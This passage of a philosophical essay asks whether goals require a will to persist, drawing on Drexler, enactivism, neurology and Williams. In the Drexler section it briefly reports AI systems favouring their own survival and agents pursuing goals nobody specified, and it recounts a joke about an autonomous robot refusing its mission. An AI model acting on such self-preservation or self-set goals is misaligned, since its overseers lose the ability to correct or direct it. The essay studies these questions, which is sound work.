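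An indifferent agent can have goals if indifference means having no feelings about the result, as with the chess program. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) say that motivation requires a ranking of states as better or worse for a goal and a directive to move towards the better ones. They accept that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Such a program would choose the means to a goal as carefully as a program that had feelings.

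An agent may also not care whether it keeps its goal. Today it wants the painting restored, but it doesn't mind whether it will still want that tomorrow. It is indifferent to its own future preferences, which is compatible with caring about the painting now.

Premise 1, that having a goal means caring how things turn out, is true if caring means having a preference and false if it means having feelings. If the argument for a will to persist uses "caring" to mean having a preference, it needs premise 2 to be that nothing can prefer one outcome to another without a stake in its own existence. That is much harder to believe than the claim that nothing can feel dread or relief without such a stake. The axioms don't support the claim about preference. They allow an agent to prefer restored paintings to damaged ones while ranking its own survival and destruction equally, other things being equal.

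### Weather Watchers and Vulcans

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but their bodies make them incapable of any behaviour. A Weather Watcher may long for rain all summer and be delighted when it comes, without ever being disposed to do anything about it.

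Strawson was arguing against the theory that a desire is a disposition to act. A defender of that theory will reply that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects to making the conditions for a disposition so broad. If the disposition only requires that someone would bring about what they want when able to, then everyone with a desire trivially has it, and it doesn't explain what desire is. This seems right to me. A Weather Watcher could bring rain only if it had a different body and perhaps control of the clouds, and what that creature would do isn't obviously a fact about the one rooted to the ground.

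In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not at its core a disposition to act, but finds little argument for Strawson's claim that it is tied to pleasure and displeasure. The example of the Weather Watchers can't support that claim, because Strawson gave them both desires and feelings, and their having both doesn't show that either requires the other.

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, conscious beings who feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He takes the name from *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans there have emotions and suppress them. Chalmers's Vulcans can still have intellectual and moral aims, such as advancing science or helping the people around them. They pursue these aims without feeling a thrill at a discovery or disappointment when an experiment fails.

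If Vulcans are possible, an agent without feelings can still prefer some outcomes to others, and in that sense it need not be indifferent. A Vulcan doctor who works through the night to save a patient has chosen one outcome over another and found the means to it. Strawson could answer that a being that can never be pleased or displeased doesn't want anything. But even then we need a word for what guides her work, and "goal" seems the obvious one.

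Neither thought experiment separates having goals from being alive. Weather Watchers and Vulcans are organisms, so someone who thinks only living things can have goals could accept both thought experiments. They do show that two familiar signs of indifference, inaction and lack of feeling, are unreliable. The Weather Watchers do nothing but are not indifferent to rain, and the Vulcans are not indifferent to science even though they feel nothing. A Weather Watcher would score 0 for rain on the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, because no system can score above 0 for something it cannot affect. The score would accurately reflect its behaviour but none of its inner life.

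### Drexler's intelligence without wants

Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) comes closest to a practical case for an intelligent agent that wants nothing. Drexler argues that we associate intelligence with self-preservation because all the intelligent creatures we know evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that don't survive long enough to reproduce pass on nothing, so all of an animal's abilities developed in the service of survival and reproduction.

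In machine learning, by contrast, training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither process rewards a particular system for lasting longer. It is often unclear what would have to last, since one application may briefly use dozens of models, and many copies of a robot may share what any of them learns. Drexler compares the process to breeding domestic animals, which has made dairy cows much more productive but much worse at surviving in the wild.

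Drexler thinks the usual result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. Planning systems could draw up alternative plans, people could choose one, and other systems could carry out limited parts of it. None of these systems would need a lasting purpose of its own, however intelligent.

The title of Drexler's essay is stronger than its argument. He allows that AI systems can represent goals and behave in goal-directed ways, including ways that favour their own survival. Language models learn from text written by people who want to live and to gain power, and the right context can bring out the same patterns. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He denies only that survival organises everything such a system does, as it organises an organism's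 behaviour. He calls these tendencies contingent because they depend on training and design, and he thinks developers can change them.

On this account, a system that plans a delivery route has a goal while it plans, since it rejects routes that would make the delivery late. It has no drive to persist, and it may have no goal once the plan is finished. If Drexler is right about how these systems work, they are counterexamples to the claim that goals presuppose a will to persist, because they have short-lived goals without such a will.

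*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, connects success at long tasks with wanting in a behaviourist sense. Wanting here means whatever keeps a system on course for a result, and it need not involve feelings. One contributor objects that a person can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. Another replies that this changes the question from whether one can plan without wanting anything to whether one can plan without wanting that particular thing. A novelist who plots the end of the world doesn't want it to happen, but does want a plot that works.

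The reply is good, but Drexler can accept most of it. A system that spends a month on a task has to keep returning to it after setbacks, so it makes sense to say that the task is its end for that month. Whether it has any end beyond the task depends on how people built it. In September 2026, Bengio described agents working towards goals nobody had specified, which shows that developers cannot take responsive agency for granted. Drexler had already allowed for such cases, but they make his word "default" look optimistic.

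Drexler also points out that arguments for AI systems seeking survival and resources as means apply only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that only reason about them. But lacking a biological drive to survive doesn't exempt a system from those arguments if it does act on a final goal.

### People who can reason but do not begin

Some brain injuries leave people able to reason but unable to start acting on their own. The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain, help to select and start actions. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984), Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who, after toxic damage to the brain, did almost nothing when left alone but became active when someone prompted them. They had little or no difficulty with movement, and their intellectual functions were normal. Brain scans showed damage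 on both sides, mainly in the globus pallidus, a part of the basal ganglia.

Laplane's group reported eight patients in 1989 with a similar condition, which neurologists now call auto-activation deficit. Michel Habib, who reviewed the disorder in 2004, uses the name athymhormia for a loss of drive accompanied by loss of interest and blunted feelings. Some patients also develop repetitive habits that resemble compulsions, so they aren't completely inactive.

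These patients' inactivity has several possible causes, so it may not show that a reasoner without drives would want nothing, even though it looks like the best evidence for that. They might no longer value anything, or they might value things as before but no longer be moved to act. Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested this in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another, the patients could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured changes in how well the patients' skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal.

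Patients with auto-activation deficit and patients with Parkinson's disease followed the instructions equally well and had similar skin responses to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was at stake. The larger sums seem to have affected the patients with auto-activation deficit emotionally without changing their effort. If so, these patients were not totally indifferent and were closer to Weather Watchers who could still move when asked.

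The evidence for that interpretation is limited, because thirteen patients is a small group and a skin response is not the same as a preference. The injury also doesn't always have this effect. In 1994, Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden reviewed 240 published cases of damage to the basal ganglia and found a loss of initiative in about 13% of them. In a 2006 review, Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois divided apathy into three kinds by cause: a failure to connect emotion with behaviour, difficulty in making plans, and a failure of self-activation. A person can therefore stop pursuing goals for reasons that have little to do with whether anything still matters to them.

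None of this shows that a drive to persist plays a special role. The patients lost initiative generally, in their hobbies and conversation as well as in looking after themselves. If they also lost the wish to go on living, it was one of many motives they lost. If all other motives depended on that wish, it would be hard to explain why prompting works, since being told to squeeze a handgrip gives nobody a new reason to live. To test whether they do depend on it, researchers would have to find people who had lost only the wish to survive and see whether their other goals disappeared with it.

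### Elliot and the card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a different kind of failure in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgery to remove a brain tumour left a patient he called Elliot with frontal lobe damage. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could think of many ways to handle a social problem, but his life fell apart through bad decisions about work, money and marriage. He told Damasio that subjects which had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. After listing possible responses to one imaginary situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

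Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that bodily feelings mark some options as good or bad before we finish reasoning about them. His group tested it with the Iowa gambling task, in which players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Players don't know how many cards they will draw or which decks are best.

| | Two risky decks | Two safer decks |
|---|---|---|
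| Winnings per card | $100 | $50 |
| Losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara and colleagues gave the task to ten healthy people and six patients with damage like Elliot's, stopping the game at intervals to ask what the players thought was going on. The healthy players began to show skin responses before reaching for the risky decks, and they switched to the safer ones before they could explain why. Three of the healthy players never worked out the explanation but still chose well, while three of the patients worked it out and kept choosing badly.

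The patients who understood the game and still lost seem to support the idea that knowledge without feeling doesn't move people to act. The claim about the healthy players has held up less well. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions during the game. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. The earlier questions had probably been too vague to reveal what players knew, so the task gives little evidence that bodily signals guided them before they knew which decks were better.

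Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to work, since the risky decks pay well at first and the large losses come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage, the kind Bechara's group had studied, then performed normally. Their difficulty on the original task may have been in changing course, rather than a general failure to be moved by what they knew. In a 2006 review of the whole theory, Barnaby Dunn and colleagues concluded that it needed more evidence to remain tenable.

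Even if Damasio is right, Elliot is a poor model of an agent without goals. He went into business ventures and remarried, so he had goals, but he was bad at choosing among them and seeing them through. His case suggests that people need feelings to make good decisions in a complicated life, but a being built differently might not.

Damasio links feeling to survival by tracing both to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions within survivable limits. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world, and that another sufficiently complex goal could demand as much intelligence. The gambling task can't settle the disagreement, because nobody's survival depended on the cards. The patients in Bechara's studies still reacted when they lost play money, but they lacked the skin response beforehand, when it might have helped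 them choose a different deck.

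## The argument that only self-maintaining things have goals

Damasio's claim linking feeling to homeostasis is about how people work. Some philosophers have made a broader argument, much older than cognitive science, that nothing can want anything unless it is already striving to keep itself in existence. If they are right, premise 2 is true, and caring how things turn out does require a stake in one's own continued existence.

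### Spinoza and Schopenhauer

Baruch Spinoza argued in Part 3 of his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as its own power allows, to persevere in its being. He reasoned that a thing can be destroyed only by something outside it, and that it opposes whatever would destroy it. Desire, for Spinoza, is this striving together with our awareness of it. We judge things to be good because we strive for them, rather than the other way around. If a woman loves a painting, he would say that it gives her joy, which is what she feels when her power to exist and act increases.

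In Spinoza's view, every desire is a form of the will to persist, which supports premise 2. But he thought stones strive too, so his idea of striving doesn't separate things that have goals from things that don't. He also rejected premise 3, saying in Part 4 that reason requires us to love ourselves and try to preserve our being. A purely rational agent without a will to persist therefore could not exist in his view, so using that view to support premise 2 rules out the agent the argument is about.

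Schopenhauer gives the argument better support. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he treats the intellect as a tool that serves the will and supplies no aims of its own. The will is a blind striving that he takes to be the inner nature of everything, from gravity to ambition. Each desire comes from a lack and has an object, but willing as a whole has no final purpose. He thought people could escape willing for a while. Someone absorbed in a landscape, for example, stops asking what it could do for them and becomes a pure knower who wants nothing. This pure knower closely resembles the purely rational agent in the strong version of the claim.

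But Schopenhauer thought "will to live" and "will" meant the same thing, because the will always wants life. If so, it is true by definition that nobody can want anything without a will to live. He also didn't think that every desire aims at the survival of the person who has it. He thought sexual love, for example, serves the species and often harms the lovers.

### From metabolism to purpose

The modern argument starts from a puzzle in Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). A tree makes its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. The parts of a watch don't make each other, and a watchmaker has to put them together for some outside purpose. Kant called an organism a natural purpose because it is "both cause and effect of itself." He thought we can't make sense of even a blade of grass without seeing it as purposive, but that this may only show how human minds have to think about living things.

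Hans Jonas answered that we are living things ourselves, so we know from our own effort and need what it is to keep going. This gives us evidence about purpose that an intellect looking on from outside would lack. Jonas found the simplest case of this in metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the same matter, a cell lasts by exchanging its matter, and it would be dead if it ever kept the same molecules for good. It therefore has to keep itself in existence from moment to moment, and Jonas thought that this need brings concern into the world. He wrote that "life says 'Yes!' to itself." Weber and Varela (2002), who build on his answer in *Life after Kant*, call this yes the "mother-value of all values."

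In the early 1970s, Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for the way a cell is organised. Its metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that metabolism can continue. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recalls that Maturana and Varela at first called living systems "purposeless" and thought purposes belonged only to an observer's description of them. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, published after his death, he and Weber held that an organism really has the purpose of maintaining its identity, and that this purpose gives its surroundings their meaning.

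In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell needs at least 20 units of stored energy to keep its membrane in repair. It has 60 and burns 2 a minute, so in 20 minutes it will start to fall apart. With 21 units left, it is producing itself just as it was at 60, so self-production alone gives no sense in which things are getting worse for it. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to regulate oneself relative to the limits of one's own viability. An adaptive cell responds to its falling energy store. It might move to where it can take in 3 units a minute, so that its store rises by 1 a minute instead of falling by 2.

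With this addition, the argument runs as follows:

1. A living thing consists of processes that would run down if they did not keep rebuilding one another. Enactive writers call this condition precariousness.
2. Some circumstances therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, whether or not anyone is watching.
3. So things can go well or badly for it, by a standard that comes from its own organisation.
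4. If it responds to the approach of its limits by turning back, it is pursuing a goal of its own.
5. Nothing without this kind of organisation has such a standard. The setting on a thermostat matters to the people in the room.
6. So only self-maintaining things have goals of their own.

The first four steps, if they work, show that the right kind of self-maintenance is enough for having a goal. According to premise 2, nothing else is enough, and that further claim depends on step 5.

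### A bacterium and a robot

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than other runs, and the bacterium drifts towards the sugar.

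According to Weber and Varela, sugar is food only because a bacterium can use it to keep itself alive, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry. Because the bacterium has needs, some things around it are worth approaching and others are worth escaping, and it swims accordingly. The enactive argument is most persuasive here, since it seems natural to say that the bacterium is seeking the sugar, and that the sugar is good for the bacterium itself and not just from an observer's point of view.

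But the biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores some it can. Mutants that could no longer break down galactose, a sugar, swam towards it anyway. With nothing else to eat, such a mutant would swim to where the galactose was most concentrated and starve there. The receptors that steer it respond to the sugar whether or not the sugar is keeping it alive.

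*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) treats this as a general problem for the enactive account. An organism's need to survive may set a standard without guiding what the organism does. High levels of radiation are bad for us by the standard of our own survival, but we can't sense them, so we don't move away. In one simulated protocell the paper examines, the modellers could work out from its metabolism which states were dangerous, but they had to add its tendency to seek food separately. Step 4 requires the standard to help guide the organism's behaviour, and the paper concludes that enactive theorists have yet to show how this happens in a real organism.

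Di Paolo's imagined robot is designed to close this gap. It loses skills it doesn't practise and may overheat when it practises them, but as he described it to Quanta Magazine, it needs those skills to restore its temperature and energy. Suppose it cools down by finding shade. If it rests too long, it forgets how to find shade, and if it practises too much, it overheats before it gets there. Everything it does therefore affects whether it can keep acting. For a language model, by contrast, the essay argues that "what it says has no bearing on what it is," so saying the wrong words does not damage the model.

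Di Paolo used to joke with his students that they might not really want an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars and suggest that they go instead. It is easy to accept that such a robot would have a preference about Mars, but less clear that a robot must be autonomous in this way to have any preferences.

Suppose the robot delivers parcels. It compares routes, avoids roadworks and goes back for anything it drops. Its engineers then give it a permanent memory, so its skills no longer fade, and a better fan, so it no longer overheats. They also arrange for technicians to replace its parts before they fail. Nothing the robot does now affects whether it survives, so on the enactive view nothing matters to it any more. Yet it still compares routes and goes back for dropped parcels. After the upgrades it has no reason to put a delivery off until tomorrow, but the delivery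 is still an end that guides what it does.

### The argument in 2026

Two papers from 2026 restate the enactive view more precisely. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Banafsheh Rafiee, separates two questions: whether a machine can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses come from the machine itself or from outside.

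Rafiee and Sutton think most AI systems fail on both counts. A program that learns to label photographs can't check a label until someone supplies the answer. A control system does better on the first question because it constantly measures how far it is from its target, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learning agent does better still, because it can evaluate an action by its much later effects, as when a sacrificed chess piece wins the game twenty moves on. But it fails on the second question like the others, because its designers wrote the reward function that rewards winning.

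They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and ask whether it would involve maintaining battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. Di Paolo's robot has to maintain all three. Most machines that anyone is likely to build would have to maintain one or two, and the theory doesn't yet specify how much self-maintenance is enough for a machine to have goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low already regulates its battery charge, which it needs to keep running.

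*A Matter of Time* tries to set clearer thresholds. It notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into a stable pattern, but that the standards for their persistence have different origins. If we credit a system with agency whenever an observer can pick out a state it seems to prefer, we lose the difference between a cell and a thermostat. The paper reserves "agency" for systems that also anticipate what may happen next and adjust how they interact with their surroundings accordingly. It treats having purposes from within as one dimension to examine among several, not as a test that would separate every organism from every possible machine, so its claim is much more cautious than step 5.

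### A body rather than a will

Even if every step of the enactive argument works, an agent could have the stake that Jonas and Di Paolo describe without wishing to go on existing, because that stake comes from having a body that will fall apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself.

Suppose two agents reason equally well. One regulates its own metabolism but has no wish to live. The other runs on a well-maintained server and wants to live more than anything. Only the first meets the enactive condition. Enactive writers would probably reply that the second agent's wish isn't real, and that an organism's regulation of its own metabolism is already a will to persist in the sense that matters. But then whether the purely rational agent has a will to persist depends on what it is made of, and premise 3, which is about what reasoning can supply, no longer bears on the conclusion.

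### Whether liability to perish amounts to valuing existence

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Nathaniel Barrett raises a different difficulty by asking whether precariousness gives an organism grounds for valuing itself. Many things, such as ice sculptures, can perish without valuing anything. Enactive writers agree, but say that an ice sculpture, unlike an organism, does nothing to keep itself going.

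A candle flame maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, the vapour burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, point out that we still don't say the flame consumes wax in order to preserve its existence, or that it values oxygen. They are questioning the step from circular processes to purposes. Maturana's theory describes organisms as the same kind of circular process but denies that they have purposes, so circularity alone can't establish that they do. Enactive writers emphasise that such a process has no natural starting point or end point, and that an observer who picks one is only choosing a convenient description. One can fairly ask why picking one stage as the goal, and treating the rest as means to it, should be any different.

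Di Paolo can answer that a flame isn't adaptive, because it does nothing special when the wax runs low. *The Challenge of Normativity* describes a system that does seem adaptive. When experimenters put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage, the beads form a branching tree in less than a minute. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy, changes shape to get round obstacles, and sweeps back and forth collecting charge from the surface of the oil. The researchers who study these trees suggest that they follow a simple rule, "behave so as to persist."

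The tree's behaviour looks like an effort to survive, but its survival may be only a side effect of using up energy quickly. Systems of this kind tend to move towards states in which they use up the available energy faster, and that rate rises sharply as the tree forms.

The beads don't make other beads, so an enactive writer could still say that the tree doesn't produce itself. García-Valdecasas replies with the example of autocatalysis, in which the molecules in a set speed up the production of more molecules of that set. He argues that such reactions meet the defining conditions of autopoiesis without having any goals. Left alone, they use up their raw materials as fast as possible and then stop, so they undermine the conditions they depend on.

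García-Valdecasas still thinks organisms can have purposes. In his view, purposes appear when several self-organising processes limit one another, so that none can run to exhaustion, and the whole works for the benefit of an individual. The biologist and anthropologist Terrence Deacon has described a simple example, which he calls an autogen. One reaction makes molecules that assemble into a shell, and the shell closes around the reaction and stops it before the ingredients run out. If the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and builds another. The proposal is ingenious, but Barrett's question about the cell also applies to the autogen. We can see that it tends to re-form, but it isn't obvious that it values re-forming.

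Others think the enactive project can succeed. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the organisational approach, which explains biological purpose by the way an organism maintains and determines itself. In the version García-Valdecasas discusses, a system's effects help to explain why the system still exists. For example, a heart pumps blood and the blood feeds the heart, so the pumping is part of the reason the heart is still there. This explains well what hearts are for, but a person can know what their heart is for and not care whether it keeps beating.

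The enactive argument seems to fail at the step from having stakes to caring. It makes a reasonable case that things can be good for bacteria in the modest sense that water is good for a fern, but caring requires more. Jonas tried to supply what was missing from our own experience of striving to live, but that experience belongs to creatures with nervous systems and feelings. It also includes wanting many things besides staying alive, so it is an odd basis for treating survival as the source of all other wants.

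### Goals that have little to do with survival

Barrett's other objection is that a standard of viability can only rule out the states in which an organism would break down, leaving all the rest equally good. For the cell with limits on its energy store, falling below 20 units is bad, and heading towards 20 may be bad as well. But if its store is steady at 60, the standard doesn't make 70 better, or make one way of staying at 60 better than another.

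Most of what people want makes no difference to whether they survive. A well-fed pianist choosing between Bach and Schubert will survive either way, and so will someone deciding whether to finish a crossword. Barrett notes that, by Di Paolo's own definition, what an organism does while its survival isn't in question may not even count as behaviour. He doubts that the value of persistence can ever be extended to explain creativity and enjoyment.

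Jonas saw part of this difficulty. If permanence were the point, he wrote, life should not have started. A rock lasts longer than a mayfly without doing anything to maintain itself. Jonas thought the question was what lasts, rather than how long it lasts. This makes his view more attractive, but it also weakens its support for premise 2, because an organism that cares about living in a certain way cares about more than continuing to exist.

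Enactive writers reply that a person maintains more than a metabolism. Weber and Varela say that an animal's identity depends on its nervous system as well as its cells. Later work extends the idea to habits and social roles, which can also maintain themselves. For example, a pianist's skill leads her to play, which keeps up the skill. Mojica (2021) says in *The enactive naturalization of normativity: from self-maintenance to situated interactions* that enactive theorists use the norm of self-maintenance to connect biological norms with cognitive and social ones. She thinks they need to go beyond that norm, as her subtitle suggests.

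The reply explains the piano well, but it changes what premise 2 means. A smoking habit also keeps itself going, since each cigarette strengthens the craving for the next. On this account the habit has its own standard, which smoking meets and quitting violates, and that standard is plainly not the smoker's survival. If a pattern that maintains itself while harming the smoker can be the source of a goal, then having a goal doesn't require an agent to have a stake in its own existence. Something similar could be true of a machine whose routines grow stronger the more it uses them.

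Some goals don't fit even the wider account. A man who plans a single surprise party for his sister is not keeping up a habit, and his goal ends once the party has succeeded. If the account counts this as maintaining his identity as a good brother, it no longer excludes anything, because any action can be described as maintaining some identity. People who knowingly give up their lives for something are the hardest cases for the account.

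### Feedback, selection and prediction

Step 5 is the claim that only self-maintenance gives a system a standard of its own. At least three other theories explain how something can have a goal, and none of them refers to survival.

The feedback theory of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguishes a thermostat from a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, because nothing in the marble measures its distance from the bottom. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that their definition has trouble with a cat waiting for a mouse at an empty mousehole. If purpose is a relation to an object that sends back signals, the cat has no purpose, because there is no mouse. The theory must therefore allow the goal to exist inside the cat in some form, such as a representation of a mouse, and a chess program has such a representation of checkmate.

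Larry Wright instead explained goals by their history. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he proposed that a creature does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about and it happens because of that tendency. A rabbit runs in order to escape if it runs because running tends to get rabbits away from foxes. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) developed a related theory, on which a trait's purpose is whatever earlier instances of it did that led to its being copied. Her theory also allows for new purposes. The mechanisms that produce desires have the function of getting desires fulfilled, so a person can want to restore a painting even though no ancestor ever did.

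These theories apply easily to trained machines. A chess program makes certain moves because moves like them led to wins in training, which nearly fits Wright's definition. But the theories also have strange results. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose, breathes it in and passes out before he can fix it. The leak continues because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its purpose. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory it has no purposes, even though it walks to Davidson's house and looks for the keys. The enactive account handles this case better, because the copy breathes, eats and keeps itself alive.

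Dennett's test of useful prediction gives the copy goals as well. Dennett used the example of a lectern to answer the common complaint that the test gives goals to everything. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That would correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew this already, so we gain nothing by talking about its wishes. Talking about a chess program's wishes helps a great deal, because someone who knows only that it wants to win can often predict its next move, and couldn't do so by studying the circuits.

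| | Feedback | Selection history | Useful prediction | Self-maintenance with adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Only through its designers | Barely | No |
| Trained chess program | Yes, as it reassesses after each move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davidson's copy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Enactive writers can accept all of these theories as accounts of behaviour, but they object that the goals aren't the system's own. The distinction goes back to Aristotle. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) recalls his example of a wooden bed. The bed can burn because it is wood, but nothing in the wood inclines it towards being slept on. Its purpose comes from the people who make and use it, whereas an oak grows by a principle within it. Fourie argues that AI systems are like beds because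 design, training and use impose ends on them from outside.

AI systems are also unlike beds, because a bed takes no action to achieve its purpose. Fourie accepts that once someone has imposed an end on an AI system, certain conditions become necessary for achieving it, and that the system may then pursue those conditions too. So an imposed end can organise behaviour just as an end that originates within the system does. It is also unclear why the source of an end should decide whose end it is. Someone whose parents pushed them into learning the violin can, twenty years later, have playing music as a goal of their own. The bacterium likewise inherited its receptors from its ancestors, through a process that it had no part in.

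Perhaps a goal becomes an agent's own when it guides the agent's choices and fits with whatever else the agent wants. We look for roughly this in the violinist. The agent needs some unity over time, but it doesn't have to be at risk. Ma and Narayanan describe a language model asked to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes, builds small software tools, compares what each brings in, and puts more effort into whatever pays best. They stipulate that it has abundant computing power and energy, so it doesn't need to maintain itself. An enactive writer can say that the money doesn't matter to this agent, but would already have to accept step 5 to say that earning it isn't the agent's goal.

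Ma and Narayanan, like Drexler, warn against drawing conclusions from the fact that the intelligent agents we know best are organisms. That fact can't show that step 5 is true, though it may explain why the step is tempting.

### Why the origin of a goal does not settle what it is

People often support premise 2 with evolution instead of metabolism. They say that animals have goals because goals helped their ancestors survive, so every goal is really about survival. This evolutionary argument is about how an organism came to be the way it is, while the enactive argument of Jonas and Di Paolo is about how it works now. A mule, for example, maintains itself as well as a horse does, so enactive writers would credit it with goals. It wants hay even though it is almost always sterile and nothing it wants will help to spread its genes.

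Freestone, who thinks self-perpetuation is the only real goal, gives the example of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Glowing bacteria live in an organ on its underside, and their light matches the night sky, so predators below can't see the squid's outline. The bacteria get sugar in return. They constantly release small amounts of a signalling substance, which drifts away in open water but builds up inside the squid until it switches on the genes for making light. Freestone says it is backwards to treat self-perpetuation as a by-product of the glow, because the arrangement exists to keep its members going and to copy their genes.

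This surely explains why the squid glows. But, as with parental love, knowing why a mechanism evolved doesn't tell us what it aims at, if it aims at anything. The bacteria respond to the concentration of a signalling substance, and they would light up in a laboratory flask containing enough of it, even though they would not be hiding a squid or getting sugar from one.

The evolutionary argument also doesn't fit the individual's will to persist very well. Freestone acknowledges that the genes, rather than the body, last in the long run. Natural selection can therefore favour a creature that wears itself out reproducing, as Pacific salmon do when they swim upriver, spawn and die. If a goal had to be about whatever it evolved to promote, the salmon's goal would be to spread its genes, and its own survival would be only a means to that.

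Dennett accepted much of this history but drew a more careful conclusion from it. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he says that the first thing able to stave off its own dissolution brought its "good" into the world, and with it the first reasons, long before anything could recognise a reason. Purposes may well have begun this way on Earth, but it doesn't follow that every later purpose has to. Similarly, the earliest clay tablets were largely accounts of things like grain and livestock, but later writing didn't have to be.

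Freestone expects the same to hold for any competent AI, since one that fails to perpetuate itself will disappear. But this kind of selection only determines which things survive. A spreadsheet program from the 1980s may survive because accountants like it, without doing anything to preserve itself. One reader objected that many people want sex but not children, so an intelligent creature can evidently pursue something other than what it evolved for. Freestone answered that if enough people live like that, we will start to disappear. Perhaps we would, but those people would still have wanted sex and not children.

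## Goals that do not depend on surviving

Premise 2 claims that caring how things turn out requires a stake in one's own continued existence. A goal that someone can achieve without surviving, or only by not surviving, tests this claim better than the example of people who want sex but not children, since those people usually want to go on living too. Bernard Williams's account of what gives people a reason to live helps to identify such goals.

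### Williams on reasons to live

The Roman poet Lucretius argued that death can't be bad for us, because the dead want nothing and so can't be frustrated. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams replied by distinguishing two kinds of desire that the living have. Conditional desires are for things we want only if we are going to be alive. Pomona College's lecture notes *Is Immortality Good?* (2023) give the examples of breathing, sleeping well and not being in pain. These desires don't give anyone a reason to live, since someone who wanted only to avoid pain could do so by being dead. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give people a reason to live.

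Williams argued that we must have some categorical desires by imagining a man who considers suicide because he expects something terrible to happen to him:

1. The man is deciding whether to go on living.
2. If he decides to go on, some desire moves him to do so.
3. A desire that assumes he will be alive can't settle the matter, because whether he will be alive is the very thing he is deciding.
4. So he has at least one desire that does not assume it.

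Williams allows in a later essay, which Gorman quotes in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, that this desire may be very general or vague. A Kantian could reject step 2, since Kant's wretched man stays alive out of duty without loving life. But that wouldn't support premise 2, because the end of doing one's duty does not come from wanting to live.

On Williams's account, a novelist wants to live because she wants to finish her novel. He thought people usually have a network of projects, so if she gave up the novel, she might still have her garden and her brother to live for. If she lost all or most of her projects, her life would have no meaning. This happens to Elina Makropulos, a singer in a Karel Čapek play who drinks an elixir that keeps her at the same age for 300 years. Eventually nothing interests her, and she refuses another dose. Mitchell-Yellin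 notes in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that for Williams even the desire to stay alive must "be sustained or filled out by some desire for something else."

If the stake that premise 2 requires is a wish to live, the premise reverses this order, because the novelist would need that wish before she could care about her novel. Williams's argument doesn't rule out the enactive view, on which the stake is that a living body can fall apart, because everyone in his examples has such a body. But Elina's body doesn't give her anything she wants to do.

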